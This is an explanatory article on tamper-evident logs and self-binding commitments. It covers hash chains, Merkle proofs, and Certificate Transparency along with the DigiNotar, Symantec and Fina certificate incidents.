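# Rule-enforcement systems that bind their own operators

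## What it means for an operator to be bound by its own rules

Rule-enforcement systems that bind their own operators are arrangements of software, keys, hardware and people that either stop whoever runs a system from breaking its rules or make a breach visible to others. Examples include public logs that nobody can secretly edit, blockchains, and servers that prove which software they run. They address a problem found in ordinary company logs. Suppose a firm stores files for its customers and logs each time an employee opens one. A customer suspects that somebody copied a file in March and asks to see the log. The firm's administrator has root access, meaning unlimited rights over the machine. Anyone with root access can alter the log in memory and on disk to hide what they did, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), a paper on audit systems, starts from that assumption. If the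 administrator copied the file, they could have removed the evidence before the customer saw the log.

Handing the log to a bigger company only shifts the problem. Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records activity in its cloud, lets customers check their log files for alterations, but the check relies on trusting Amazon. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI systems, that trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

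The operator of a system is the person or organisation that runs it and could ordinarily change its software, records or rules. Self-binding means arranging the system so that the operator cannot break its rules, or cannot do so unnoticed. Such bindings differ in strength. Some make a breach impossible. For example, a storage firm cannot read its customers' encrypted files if it never holds the key. Others make a breach depend on several people, as when two managers must each supply a key. The weakest leave the operator free to break the rule but ensure that others can see the breach. A tamper-evident log, for instance, reveals any alteration, whereas a tamper-resistant log is hard to alter at all. Visibility helps only if someone looks and can act on what they find, such as by suing or taking their business elsewhere.

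### Why anyone would want to be bound

A promise to behave well is easy to make, and the other side knows it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying that he will not go higher does not convince the seller. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Giving up the freedom to pay more helps the buyer, but only if he cannot undo the commitment and the seller can see it.

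An operator that can edit its own log is in the position of the buyer before the bet. Brian Kuan, who wrote a small logging program for AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as calling other software), says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that "vendors volunteer because it closes deals." Kuan hopes to sell a service built around such logs and concedes that most adopters so far are engineers and researchers trying it out, so this commercial motive is more plausible than demonstrated.

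In *Ulises revisitado*, an essay on constitutions and self-binding, the political theorist Jon Elster describes what happens when rulers cannot bind themselves. After China liberalised farming in the 1980s, farmers could not tell whether the policy would last, and they often spent their profits on luxuries instead of investing them in the land. China's leaders may well have wanted to commit to leaving the farms alone, but Elster argues that because they held all the power, they had no way to stop themselves from interfering.

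Schelling also saw how a commitment can be undone. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the buyer had bet with many people, reaching and persuading them all might cost too much. In a footnote, Schelling suggests another remedy, which is to use institutions whose business is holding other people's commitments and whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Computer systems use versions of both remedies, with multiple keyholders and outside witnesses.

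People bind themselves against their own later wishes too. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie, and a sleeper who puts the alarm clock across the room. Many such arrangements need a helper, and Schelling asks whether a friend who has promised to hold someone to a rule may keep that promise after the person releases the friend from it. The designer of a self-binding computer system has to answer the same question in advance, because the operator who asked for the restriction may later ask for its removal.

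In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The philosopher Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), compared this with kings who instruct their judges to disregard any royal command that violates established law. Elster's earlier work had treated some democratic institutions, including independent central banks, as self-binding of this kind.

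Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, came to doubt his earlier view that people in politics bind themselves. He credits the change to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds the remark too stark but nearer the truth than his old view. He adds that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also constrained others by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

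Some of the constitutional rules in Elster's essay bind people other than those who made them. The French constitution of 1791 forbade the king, as head of the executive, to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent, and he had no part in making that rule. Similarly, if 51 per cent of a constitution's framers favour a property right but expect to lose their majority, they can bind their successors by requiring a 67 per cent vote to repeal it. Elster also points out that an individual can bind himself through an institution he does not control, such as a bank that locks up his savings for a year, while a society has almost nothing outside itself that could bind it. He still accepts some cases of deliberate self-binding, as when Hungary's constituent parliament of 1989–90 created a court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws.

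In one of his examples, a statute required a two-thirds majority for Poland's parliament to overturn decisions of the constitutional court. But a simple majority could amend the statute, so the two-thirds requirement hardly bound parliament.

Elster's doubts also apply to companies. A logging policy that restricts junior staff but exempts the directors binds others, whatever the company calls it. A policy that the directors can easily rewrite has the same defect as the Polish case. But a company is better placed than a nation in one respect, because it has many outsiders to whom it can give the power to enforce its rules. *Parchment and Politics*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, tries to explain what could bind a political community to its rules. For computer systems, cryptography provides some ways to bind the operator.

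### Hashes, signatures and shared approval

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or record that changes completely if any of the content changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the 64-character hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but there is no known practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a contract can therefore check later whether a contract they are shown is the same one.

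A signer produces a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a clerk signs "pay Ann 100 euros" and someone changes the figure to 900, the check fails. But the signature only ties a message to a key. The clerk can sign a contradictory message tomorrow and backdate it, so an operator's signature on its own log binds the operator very little unless an outsider has kept the earlier version and can show both.

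Threshold approval, also written k-of-n, requires at least k of n named keyholders to consent to an action. A charity might use a 2-of-3 rule, giving keys to three trustees and having its bank refuse any transfer with fewer than two signatures. The account stays usable if one trustee loses a key, and one dishonest trustee cannot take the money, though two working together can.

A hash chain links records so that each one depends on everything before it. *Accountability of Things* (2023), which describes a logging scheme for smart devices, gives the rule as

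$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(l_i))$$

where $l_i$ is the new record, $H$ is the hash function, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous value in the chain and the double bar means joining two strings end to end. The chain starts from a random value $h_0$. Any change to an early record alters every later value. (Large public logs arrange their hashes in a branching structure, a Merkle tree, which keeps the checks short.)

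Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who invented the method while at the research company Bellcore, wanted a way to prove when a digital document was created. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* sets the goal of preventing users from back-dating a document, even if the operator of the time-stamping service colludes with them.

### Rewriting a chain of three records

A chain does not achieve this by itself. For example, the storage firm's log has three records, and each chain value is shortened here to three invented characters. Ben, the administrator, wants to change "copies" to "opens" in the second record.

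| Record | Original chain value | Value after Ben's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, Ana opens file 12 | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| 2. 09:05, Ben copies file 12 (rewritten: Ben opens file 12) | 4e9 | b20 |
| 3. 09:10, Ana closes file 12 | d55 | 08f |

If Ben edits only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain gets b20 for the second record, sees 4e9 stored beside it, and knows that something is wrong. If he also replaces 4e9 with b20, the third record no longer matches, so he has to recompute that value too and store 08f. A computer can do all this in a fraction of a second, and the new chain passes every internal check. Only someone who wrote down d55 beforehand and kept it where Ben could not reach it can tell that the log has changed.

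Deleting the end of the log is easier still. The first two records form a valid chain without the third, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genome designs for biological dangers, reports this weakness in its released software. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so the chain catches accidents and unprivileged tampering but does not detect a rewrite by the administrator. The remedy is for an outside party to hold the latest hash and the number of records. The software has a place to connect such a party but does not supply one.

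Secret keys protect a log better against intruders than against its operator. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a scheme in which the logging system shares a secret with an auditor at the start and replaces that secret each time it signs a record. An attacker who breaks in at noon finds only the noon secret and cannot forge the morning's entries. But the scheme assumes that the attacker could not read the secrets before gaining root access, and an operator has had root access all along.

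The company Surety has run Haber and Stornetta's method commercially since 1995, publishing the current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). Surety could rewrite its own files, but not the hashes already in print. Kuan's logging program relies on a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the record count and the latest hash. As Help Net Security explains, a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer. Even an independent witness can confirm only records that existed when it checked, so if the software never logged the copying of file 12, every hash will still match.

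### Ways round a binding, and how to test one

An operator that wants to escape its own rules can do so in several ways. It can rewrite the record, as Ben did. Changing the rule is often simpler. The firm could cut its log retention period from seven years to thirty days, then delete the March logs without breaking the rule. Elster reports that India's parliament regularly did something similar, amending the constitution whenever the supreme court struck down a law. The operator can also change the software, by shipping an update that no longer logs what administrators do. Outsiders who inspect only the log will not notice, so some systems add attestation, a hardware chip's signed statement of which software a machine is running.

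The remaining way for an operator to escape its own rules is to use an exception. Most serious systems include an override, a power to set the ordinary rules aside, because no one can foresee every emergency. Elster cites a delegate to the Philadelphia convention of 1787 who hated paper money but, for this reason, would not ban the legislature from issuing it. However, a power granted for one purpose can be used for another. Charles de Gaulle introduced direct election of the French president by calling a referendum under an article that most jurists thought did not apply to constitutional amendments.

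Four questions test how well a binding closes these routes:

1. Can one insider change the rule or the record alone?
2. Can a change be hidden?
3. Can it take effect before outsiders can react?
4. Does the binding hold if all the insiders agree to break it?

The third question is about time delay, a compulsory wait between approving a change and its taking effect. Constitutions often use such waits. Norway requires one parliament to propose an amendment and another to adopt it. Bulgaria accepts a smaller majority after a longer wait. An amendment passes there with three quarters of all members in three votes on three different days, but one that wins at least two thirds can be reintroduced after two to five months and pass with two thirds. A wait protects outsiders only if they learn of the change while it is pending and can object or leave.

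An ordinary company log fails on all four counts. Suppose the storage firm chains its records and prints the latest hash in a newspaper every Sunday. Ben can still rewrite anything recorded since last Sunday, alone and undetected. He can also alter older records immediately, but anyone who checks the log against the newspaper will find out. This protection holds even if the entire staff helps him, but it ends if the directors stop chaining the log and nobody outside asks why the Sunday notice has disappeared.

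## Certificate Transparency: public logs that expose certificate authorities

Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and Certificate Transparency records the certificates they issue in public logs. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that the public key it receives belongs to the bank and not to somebody who controls the local wifi. The bank therefore presents a certificate, a signed statement tying its domain name to its public key. To get one, the bank proves to an authority that it controls the domain, for instance by adding a random value chosen by the authority to the domain's public records. The authority then signs the certificate. Browsers and operating systems come with a root store, a list of the authorities whose signatures they accept.

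Nearly every certificate authority can sign for any domain name. An authority can issue a certificate for a foreign bank it has never dealt with, and every browser that trusts the authority will accept it. According to Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, there are hundreds of root authorities, and each is a single point of failure. A bank gains little protection by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker can get a certificate from a careless one.

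### The break-in at DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack. The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the part that held the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. It had missed a certificate covering all of Google's subdomains. For weeks someone used that certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August, when the certificate's contents appeared in public.

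DigiNotar could not determine which other certificates the intruder had issued, because it generally kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. This put the intruder in the same position as Ben, the storage firm's administrator. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but warned that there might be more, since the absence of a suspicious log entry did not rule out a rogue certificate. Nobody could reliably separate the good certificates from the bad. De Tomas Colatin recounts in *DigiNotar (2011)* that all of the company's certificates were blacklisted and the company went bankrupt.

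Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, designed Certificate Transparency in response. It aims to detect false certificates, not to prevent them. The Educated Guesswork essay *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* explains why prevention is hard. Outsiders cannot directly verify who owns a domain name, so somebody has to judge. A fully automatic rule could tie each name to a key, but then an owner who lost the key would also lose the name. An authority with the discretion to help that owner can also abuse that discretion.

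### From a request to a working certificate

When a bakery requests a certificate for its online shop, the authority checks that the bakery controls the domain name and prepares a pre-certificate. According to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*, this document contains everything the final certificate will contain, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority logs the pre-certificate instead of the final certificate to avoid a circular problem described in Google's *Transparent Logging*. The final certificate has to carry evidence of logging, but adding that evidence changes the certificate.

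The authority sends the pre-certificate to several logs run by companies such as Google, Cloudflare and DigiCert. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. Proof that the entry was already in the log would be stronger, but the designers gave it up for speed. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023) points out that authorities issue certificates within seconds. If the authority had to wait for a log that published its list once a day, the bakery's shop could stay offline for up to a day.

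That period is getting shorter. Since April 2025, Chrome has accepted applications from a newer type of log, which Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires to add entries within one minute. Let's Encrypt, a large authority that also runs logs, announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) that it would shut down its older ones on 28 February 2026.

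The authority puts the promises into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the bakery, which installs it like any other. When a customer visits the shop, Chrome checks the certificate for SCTs. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs SCTs from two different logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two must come from logs with different operators. A certificate without them fails Chrome's check. Treitz found, through documentation and testing, that Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave also enforce the logging rule. A copy of Chrome stops enforcing it after 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs.

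Monitors download the entries from the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates for their domains. Anyone can run a monitor, and several companies offer the service. If the bakery receives an alert about a certificate it never requested, it can complain to the authority and to the browser makers.

An authority that issues a false certificate for the bakery must therefore either log it, where the bakery can find it, or keep it out of the logs, in which case the main browsers will reject it.

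Google made certificate authorities take part in logging by threatening to have Chrome reject unlogged certificates. Logging meant extra work for an authority and did little for its own customers, whom an attacker could still impersonate through a different authority. Educated Guesswork compares Google's threat to a game of chicken, because a browser that fails on too many websites loses its users. Google therefore first had to win over enough authorities that few sites would break. In Elster's terms, browser makers were binding others, the authorities, rather than themselves. Google tightened the requirements slightly on 15 June 2026, when its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) began requiring authorities to log every pre-certificate before issuing the certificate itself.

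### A tree of eight certificates

Let's Encrypt alone was issuing more than three million certificates a day when Educated Guesswork described the system, so few people could download and compare whole logs. The logs therefore arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, whose top hash, the root, depends on every entry below it. In a log of eight certificates, C1 to C8, the log's software hashes each certificate, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one is left. H and the double bar mean the same as in the hash chain.

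| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single certificates | h1 = H(C1), h2 = H(C2) and so on up to h8 = H(C8) |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6), h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78) |
| Root | R8 = H(h1234 ‖ h5678) |

The log operator signs the root hash and publishes it. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, describes this hash as a snapshot of all the records in the log. Because the hash is signed, the operator cannot later deny having published it.

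An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the tree. Suppose the bakery's certificate is C3. Someone who has C3 and the signed root asks the log for a proof and receives three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The check then takes three steps:

1. Hash C3 to get h3, and combine it with h4 to get h34.
2. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
3. Combine h1234 with h5678 to get the root.

If the result equals the signed root, C3 is in the log. To fake the proof for a missing certificate, the log operator would have to find other inputs that produce the same root, which the hash function makes impractical.

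Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Eight is 2 to the power of 3, so a log of eight certificates needs three hashes. Two billion lies between 2 to the power of 30 and 2 to the power of 31, so a log of that size needs at most 31. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the whole proof is at most 992 bytes. With the simple hash chain described earlier, checking the first of two billion records against the latest hash would require the hash of every later record, about 64 gigabytes.

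The rule for choosing the hashes works for a log of any size. Laurie (2012), in *Certificate Transparency*, the designers' draft of the standard, numbers the entries from 0 and takes k to be the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries, n. For entry m, the proof is

$$\text{PATH}(m, D[0{:}n]) = \begin{cases} \text{PATH}(m, D[0{:}k]) : \text{MTH}(D[k{:}n]) & \text{if } m < k \\ \text{PATH}(m-k, D[k{:}n]) : \text{MTH}(D[0{:}k]) & \text{if } k \le m < n \end{cases}$$

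Here D[a:b] means the entries from a up to b − 1, MTH is the root of the tree built on those entries, and the colon between two terms joins lists. The path in a log with one entry is empty. Otherwise, the rule splits the log in two, adds the hash of the part that does not contain the entry, and repeats this on the part that does. C3 is entry 2 of 8, counting from zero, so the first split, at four, adds h5678, the second, at two, adds h12, and the last adds h4.

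An inclusion proof reveals nothing about whether the log operator has altered or removed other entries. For that, a monitor uses a consistency proof, which compares two sizes of the same tree. Suppose the monitor saved the signed root when the log held six certificates. The same splitting rule gives that root as

$$R_6 = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56})$$

After two more certificates arrive, the root is

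$$R_8 = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}))$$

The log sends the monitor the hashes h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor combines the first two and checks that the result matches the R6 it saved. It then uses all three to compute R8 and compares that with the new signed root. If both match, the first six certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

If the log operator had secretly replaced C3 between the two visits, h1234 would have changed. The old value would still produce R6 but not the new root, and the new value would do the reverse, so no single value would pass both checks. However, the proof compares the log only with what the same monitor saw before, so it does not expose a split view.

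### How far the logs bind an authority

Someone with access to an authority's signing system can still issue a false certificate alone, as DigiNotar's intruder did. But neither that person nor the authority's entire staff acting together could remove the log entry afterwards, because other companies hold the logs. Chrome would accept a false certificate that stayed out of public view only if two log operators promised to publish an entry for it and never did. Some companies, including DigiCert and Sectigo, both issue certificates and run logs, and the requirement for two operators stops any of them from relying only on its own logs. Treitz's formal analysis found that the basic scheme can identify the guilty party only if the log's operator is honest.

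A certificate works without delay once it carries its SCTs, which can be a day before its entry appears in an older log. An attacker may need only minutes, so logging can shorten the time a false certificate remains usable but cannot prevent its first use.

The scheme also does not constrain browser makers. Google writes Chrome's rules, runs logs and issues certificates. Its log policy allows the Chrome team to remove any log "at any time, and for any reason."

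### Symantec loses its place in the browsers

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an Extended Validation pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Authorities also check the owner's legal identity for Extended Validation certificates, and Chrome had required these certificates to be logged since January of that year. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found the pre-certificate in the logs. It was valid for only one day and came from an internal Symantec test, and Google had no reason to think that anyone had used it against its users.

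The larger problem was how little Symantec knew about its own certificates. It reported issuing 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work." Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, along with 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, dates the start of the practice to April 2009 in its list *CA/Symantec Issues*.

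As its first sanction, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016 or risk warnings in Chrome. A heavier sanction followed a second case, which began in January 2017 when someone posted evidence of further questionable certificates to a Mozilla discussion group. The investigation showed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about those organisations' security deficiencies. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) called this part of a pattern that had made the Chrome team lose confidence in Symantec.

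Chrome withdrew its trust in Symantec's certificates in stages, because a sudden withdrawal would have broken the sites of Symantec's customers. The version planned for April 2018 rejected certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when full logging became compulsory for Symantec. The version planned for October 2018 rejected all certificates from the old infrastructure. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building a new one. Companies could switch the ban off on their own machines until January 2019, according to Google (2018).

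Treitz cites Symantec as a success for the logs, and they clearly exposed the test certificates. The logs deserve less of the credit for the final decision, which also rested on what investigators learned about failings in Symantec's supervision of its partners, which logs do not record. Even so, the first entry led people to look for others, and they could do this without relying on Symantec's own account because they had an independent record, which did not exist at DigiNotar.

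Punishment was slow. Three years passed between the discovery of the google.com pre-certificate and the planned date of the full ban.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Google reads the logs carefully, but other domain owners may not. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the numerical address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Some devices connect to it over an encrypted link, which requires the server to present a certificate for 1.1.1.1 itself. An attacker who had a false certificate for that address and could intercept a user's traffic could read these lookups and alter the answers.

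Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's IP address 1.1.1.1 without permission, according to Cloudflare's own account, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Each certificate was valid for a year. Fina revoked some within minutes, but three were still valid when the problem became public in September 2025, including one issued in May. Fina said that it had been testing its systems and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. It also told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, which Cloudflare could not verify. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but said it would probably not see an attack made on the path between a user and its servers.

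All twelve certificates were in the public logs, where Cloudflare could have found them. The company runs a log and a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed Fina's for three reasons. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had not built good enough filters for the alerts it did receive, and it managed too many names for staff to review every alert by hand. It also had not switched on alerts for all of its own domains, because they were so noisy.

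Outsiders noticed the certificates first. A post about them appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September. People reported them through Cloudflare's channel for security flaws on 2 September and again early on 3 September, but the staff who sorted incoming reports misjudged these both times. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team at 10:59 on 3 September. Cloudflare contacted Fina, Microsoft and the EU body within an hour and a half. Microsoft had begun blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

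As with Symantec, one discovery led to others. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described three of the certificates on a Mozilla mailing list. By the next day, readers had searched the logs and found more apparent faults, including a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and domain names containing spaces.

Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, which exposed Windows and programs that rely on that store, such as the Edge browser. Fina also appeared on an EU list of trusted providers. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not trust Fina by default, so an attacker could not have used the certificates against people who kept those defaults.

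Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because most programs that look up website names, unlike browsers, do not check for SCTs. Even if Fina had never logged the certificates, any of those programs that trusted Fina would have accepted them. Fina therefore did not face an authority's usual choice between exposure in the logs and rejection by the browser. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed format that would build the logging into the certificate itself. Programs that accepted only this format would no longer depend on an authority's willingness to log.

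Even with better formats, someone still has to read the entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares a log to a shop's security cameras: thefts go unnoticed if nobody watches the footage. Cloudflare had the expertise, the software and a strong interest in watching, and it still missed twelve entries over a year and a half. A small firm is likely to do worse. Shorter-lived certificates would limit the damage. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on certificate security, notes that Let's Encrypt's certificates for IP addresses last about six days. With that lifetime, Fina's May certificate would have expired before June.

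A public log binds a certificate authority only if people read the log and someone can punish the authority. Google could threaten Symantec with the loss of Chrome's users. The makers of Chrome and Firefox had no such power over Fina because they had never trusted it. Only Microsoft and the EU authorities were left to act, and Microsoft blocked the individual certificates. Cloudflare urged anyone whose root store included Fina to review whether it belonged there. Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates at the time, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, yet Windows accepted its signature for any site in the world. The blog adds that attackers can also search the logs for small, careless authorities that a major root store still trusts.

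## Keeping the log operators honest: audits and outside witnesses

Outsiders found Fina's certificates because the log operators had listed them as promised. An operator working with an attacker could break that promise by signing a timestamp for a false certificate and never listing it, an attack called omission. It could also create a split view by keeping two versions of its log, one with the false certificate and one without, and showing them to different people.

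### Who would notice

Suppose an attacker has bribed a certificate authority and two log operators and wants to impersonate the bakery's shop. The authority prepares a false certificate, and both operators sign SCTs for it but never add it to their logs. A customer's browser finds two valid SCTs and accepts the certificate. The bakery's monitor downloads both logs but can't detect the false certificate, because neither log contains it. The consistency proofs also pass, because neither log has changed or removed an existing entry.

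The evidence is in the false certificate, which carries the SCTs. Anyone who has it can wait for the deadline to pass, request an inclusion proof from each log and show that the operator broke its promise. But only the attackers and the customers under attack have the certificate. The customers' browsers could request the proof, but Treitz and co-author Robert Künnemann found no major browser that does. The request takes time and reveals to the log operator which site the customer is visiting.

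A split view would pass even that check. In the log of eight certificates, the operator could build one tree with the false certificate as C8 and another with a harmless one in its place, then sign both roots. The browser gets a valid inclusion proof for the first tree, while the monitor downloads the second. As long as the operator keeps extending both trees, the browser and the monitor each see a log that only grows. Comparing the two signed roots exposes the fraud, because a log that works properly has only one root for each size. Browsers do not ask for inclusion proofs today, so an attacker does not need a split view and can hide the false certificate by keeping it out of the log.

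Anyone who can use a log's signing key can produce a false SCT without help, but an attacker needs SCTs from two operators. At the time of the study, each browser accepted logs from a pool of seven or eight operators, and the attacker can choose any two. Treitz and Künnemann conclude that with a pool of seven, at least six must be honest or unwilling to collude. The pools are almost identical across browsers. Websites have no reason to use a log that Chrome rejects, so Google in effect chooses the logs for everyone.

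### Auditing and gossip

Treitz and Künnemann tested possible remedies with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a security protocol for attacks and can prove that the model allows none. Their attacker controls the network and can take over authorities, log operators and monitors, but cannot break signatures or hashes. They tested for accountability, which requires that whenever a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone who caused this and nobody else.

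Plain Certificate Transparency failed when the logs were dishonest, because even an honest monitor has no grounds to blame the certificate authority or the log operator when a log omits a certificate.

Auditing the SCTs removes the dependence on honest logs. Browsers send a monitor the certificates they have received, together with the SCTs, so the monitor can learn that a certificate exists even if the log omits it. The monitor can then ask the bakery whether the certificate is genuine, to catch an authority that issued a false one, and check the log for the entry, to catch an operator that left it out.

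Gossip can expose a dishonest log operator but not the authority that signed a false certificate. Users pass on the signed roots they have seen instead of the certificates. A monitor that receives a root from a split view can prove that the root conflicts with its own copy of the log. But because a root is only a hash, the monitor cannot tell from it whether the hidden certificate was false or which authority signed it. A dishonest operator could even raise a false alarm by hiding a legitimate certificate.

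| Scheme | What users send to the monitor | Exposes a dishonest log operator? | Exposes the authority if the log operator is dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | Nothing | No | No |
| Auditing | Certificates with their SCTs | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip | Signed roots | Yes | No |

These results assume an honest monitor. A monitor could receive a false certificate and ignore it, and nobody would know. Treitz and Künnemann show that signed receipts from the monitor would solve this in their model, but do not give a detailed design.

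Chrome was the only browser in which they found auditing. It audits a random selection of certificates, only for users who have opted in, and sends them to a monitor run by Google. If Chrome audits each certificate with probability p, and an attacker shows a false one to users n times, the chance that at least one reaches the monitor is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a hypothetical audit rate of one in 10,000, an attack on 300,000 users, about as many as in the DigiNotar case, would almost certainly be caught. An attack on 100 people would have about a 1 per cent chance of detection, and these audits would not detect an attack on Firefox users alone. Auditing therefore deters mass interception far better than it protects a few chosen victims, such as dissidents. It also reduces users' privacy somewhat, since the certificates reveal which sites they visited, and Google checks a set of logs that includes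 its own.

### Twenty-three failures and no known fraud

Log operators sometimes break their promises, though apparently by accident. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Never listed a certificate after signing an SCT for it | 6 | 6 |
| Listed certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
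| Went offline for several days | 5 | 3 |
| Published inconsistent signed roots | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Held an entry that did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Had its private key compromised | 1 | 1 |

The largest group of failures stems from the decision to let operators promise to list a certificate before adding it to the log. Some logs accepted certificates faster than they could add them, and some lost certificates. Ayer attributes six failures to this decision and suspects it in four more whose cause is unknown. Another six came from keeping the entries in ordinary databases, which are hard to repair after a fault. Two were configuration mistakes: in 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to a live log's storage. Ayer attributes two failures to cosmic rays and one each to manual administration, a shortage of resources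 and a security breach.

None of the listed causes is deliberate rewriting. But from outside, the six cases of unlisted certificates look exactly like deliberate omission, and two trees signed with one key look like a split view. A monitor can prove that a log is inconsistent, but not why. Because four causes are unknown, the count is good evidence that fraud is rare but doesn't show that it has never happened.

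Ayer recommends that a log sign and store its new root before it returns an SCT. Combined with simpler storage and software that detects configuration mistakes, this would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The newer logs at Let's Encrypt already work this way. Aas explains that they hold each submission until they have added it, which makes their replies slightly slower.

### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

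On 30 June 2021 Cert Spotter, a monitor run by Ayer, computed the root of the first 65,569,149 entries in the Yeti 2022 log. The result did not match the root that the log operator had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes tracing the fault to entry 65,562,066. Ayer calculated the correct hash of that entry and tried flipping each bit in turn until the result matched a hash in the tree. The matching flip changed the first byte from b7 to b6. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit before the operator signed the root.

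The operator could not repair the log, because the rules that prevent tampering also prevent honest corrections. To replace the entry with one that matched the wrong hash, it would have had to break the hash function. It had also already signed a root for a log of that size, so signing a corrected one would have been evidence of a split view.

On the mailing list where browser makers and log operators discuss such problems, Andrew Ayer pointed out that the wrong hash also made the SCT for that entry impossible to audit. An auditor would search for the correct hash, which was not in the tree, so it would seem as if the operator had left the certificate out.

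The operator closed Yeti 2022 to new entries, and web users noticed nothing. Under Chrome's and Apple's rules at the time, a certificate needed at least one SCT from a log that was still approved. It also needed the full number of SCTs from logs that had been approved when they signed. If the bakery's certificate had one SCT from Yeti and one from a log that had not failed, it met both conditions and kept working. Only a certificate whose logs had all failed would have needed early replacement. Seven logs had failed before Yeti, also without affecting users.

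This tolerance created a risk in 2020. After someone compromised a log's private key, browser makers retired the log in the usual way and kept counting its old SCTs towards the total. An attacker with the key could forge and backdate more SCTs, and would then have needed the help of only one approved log instead of two.

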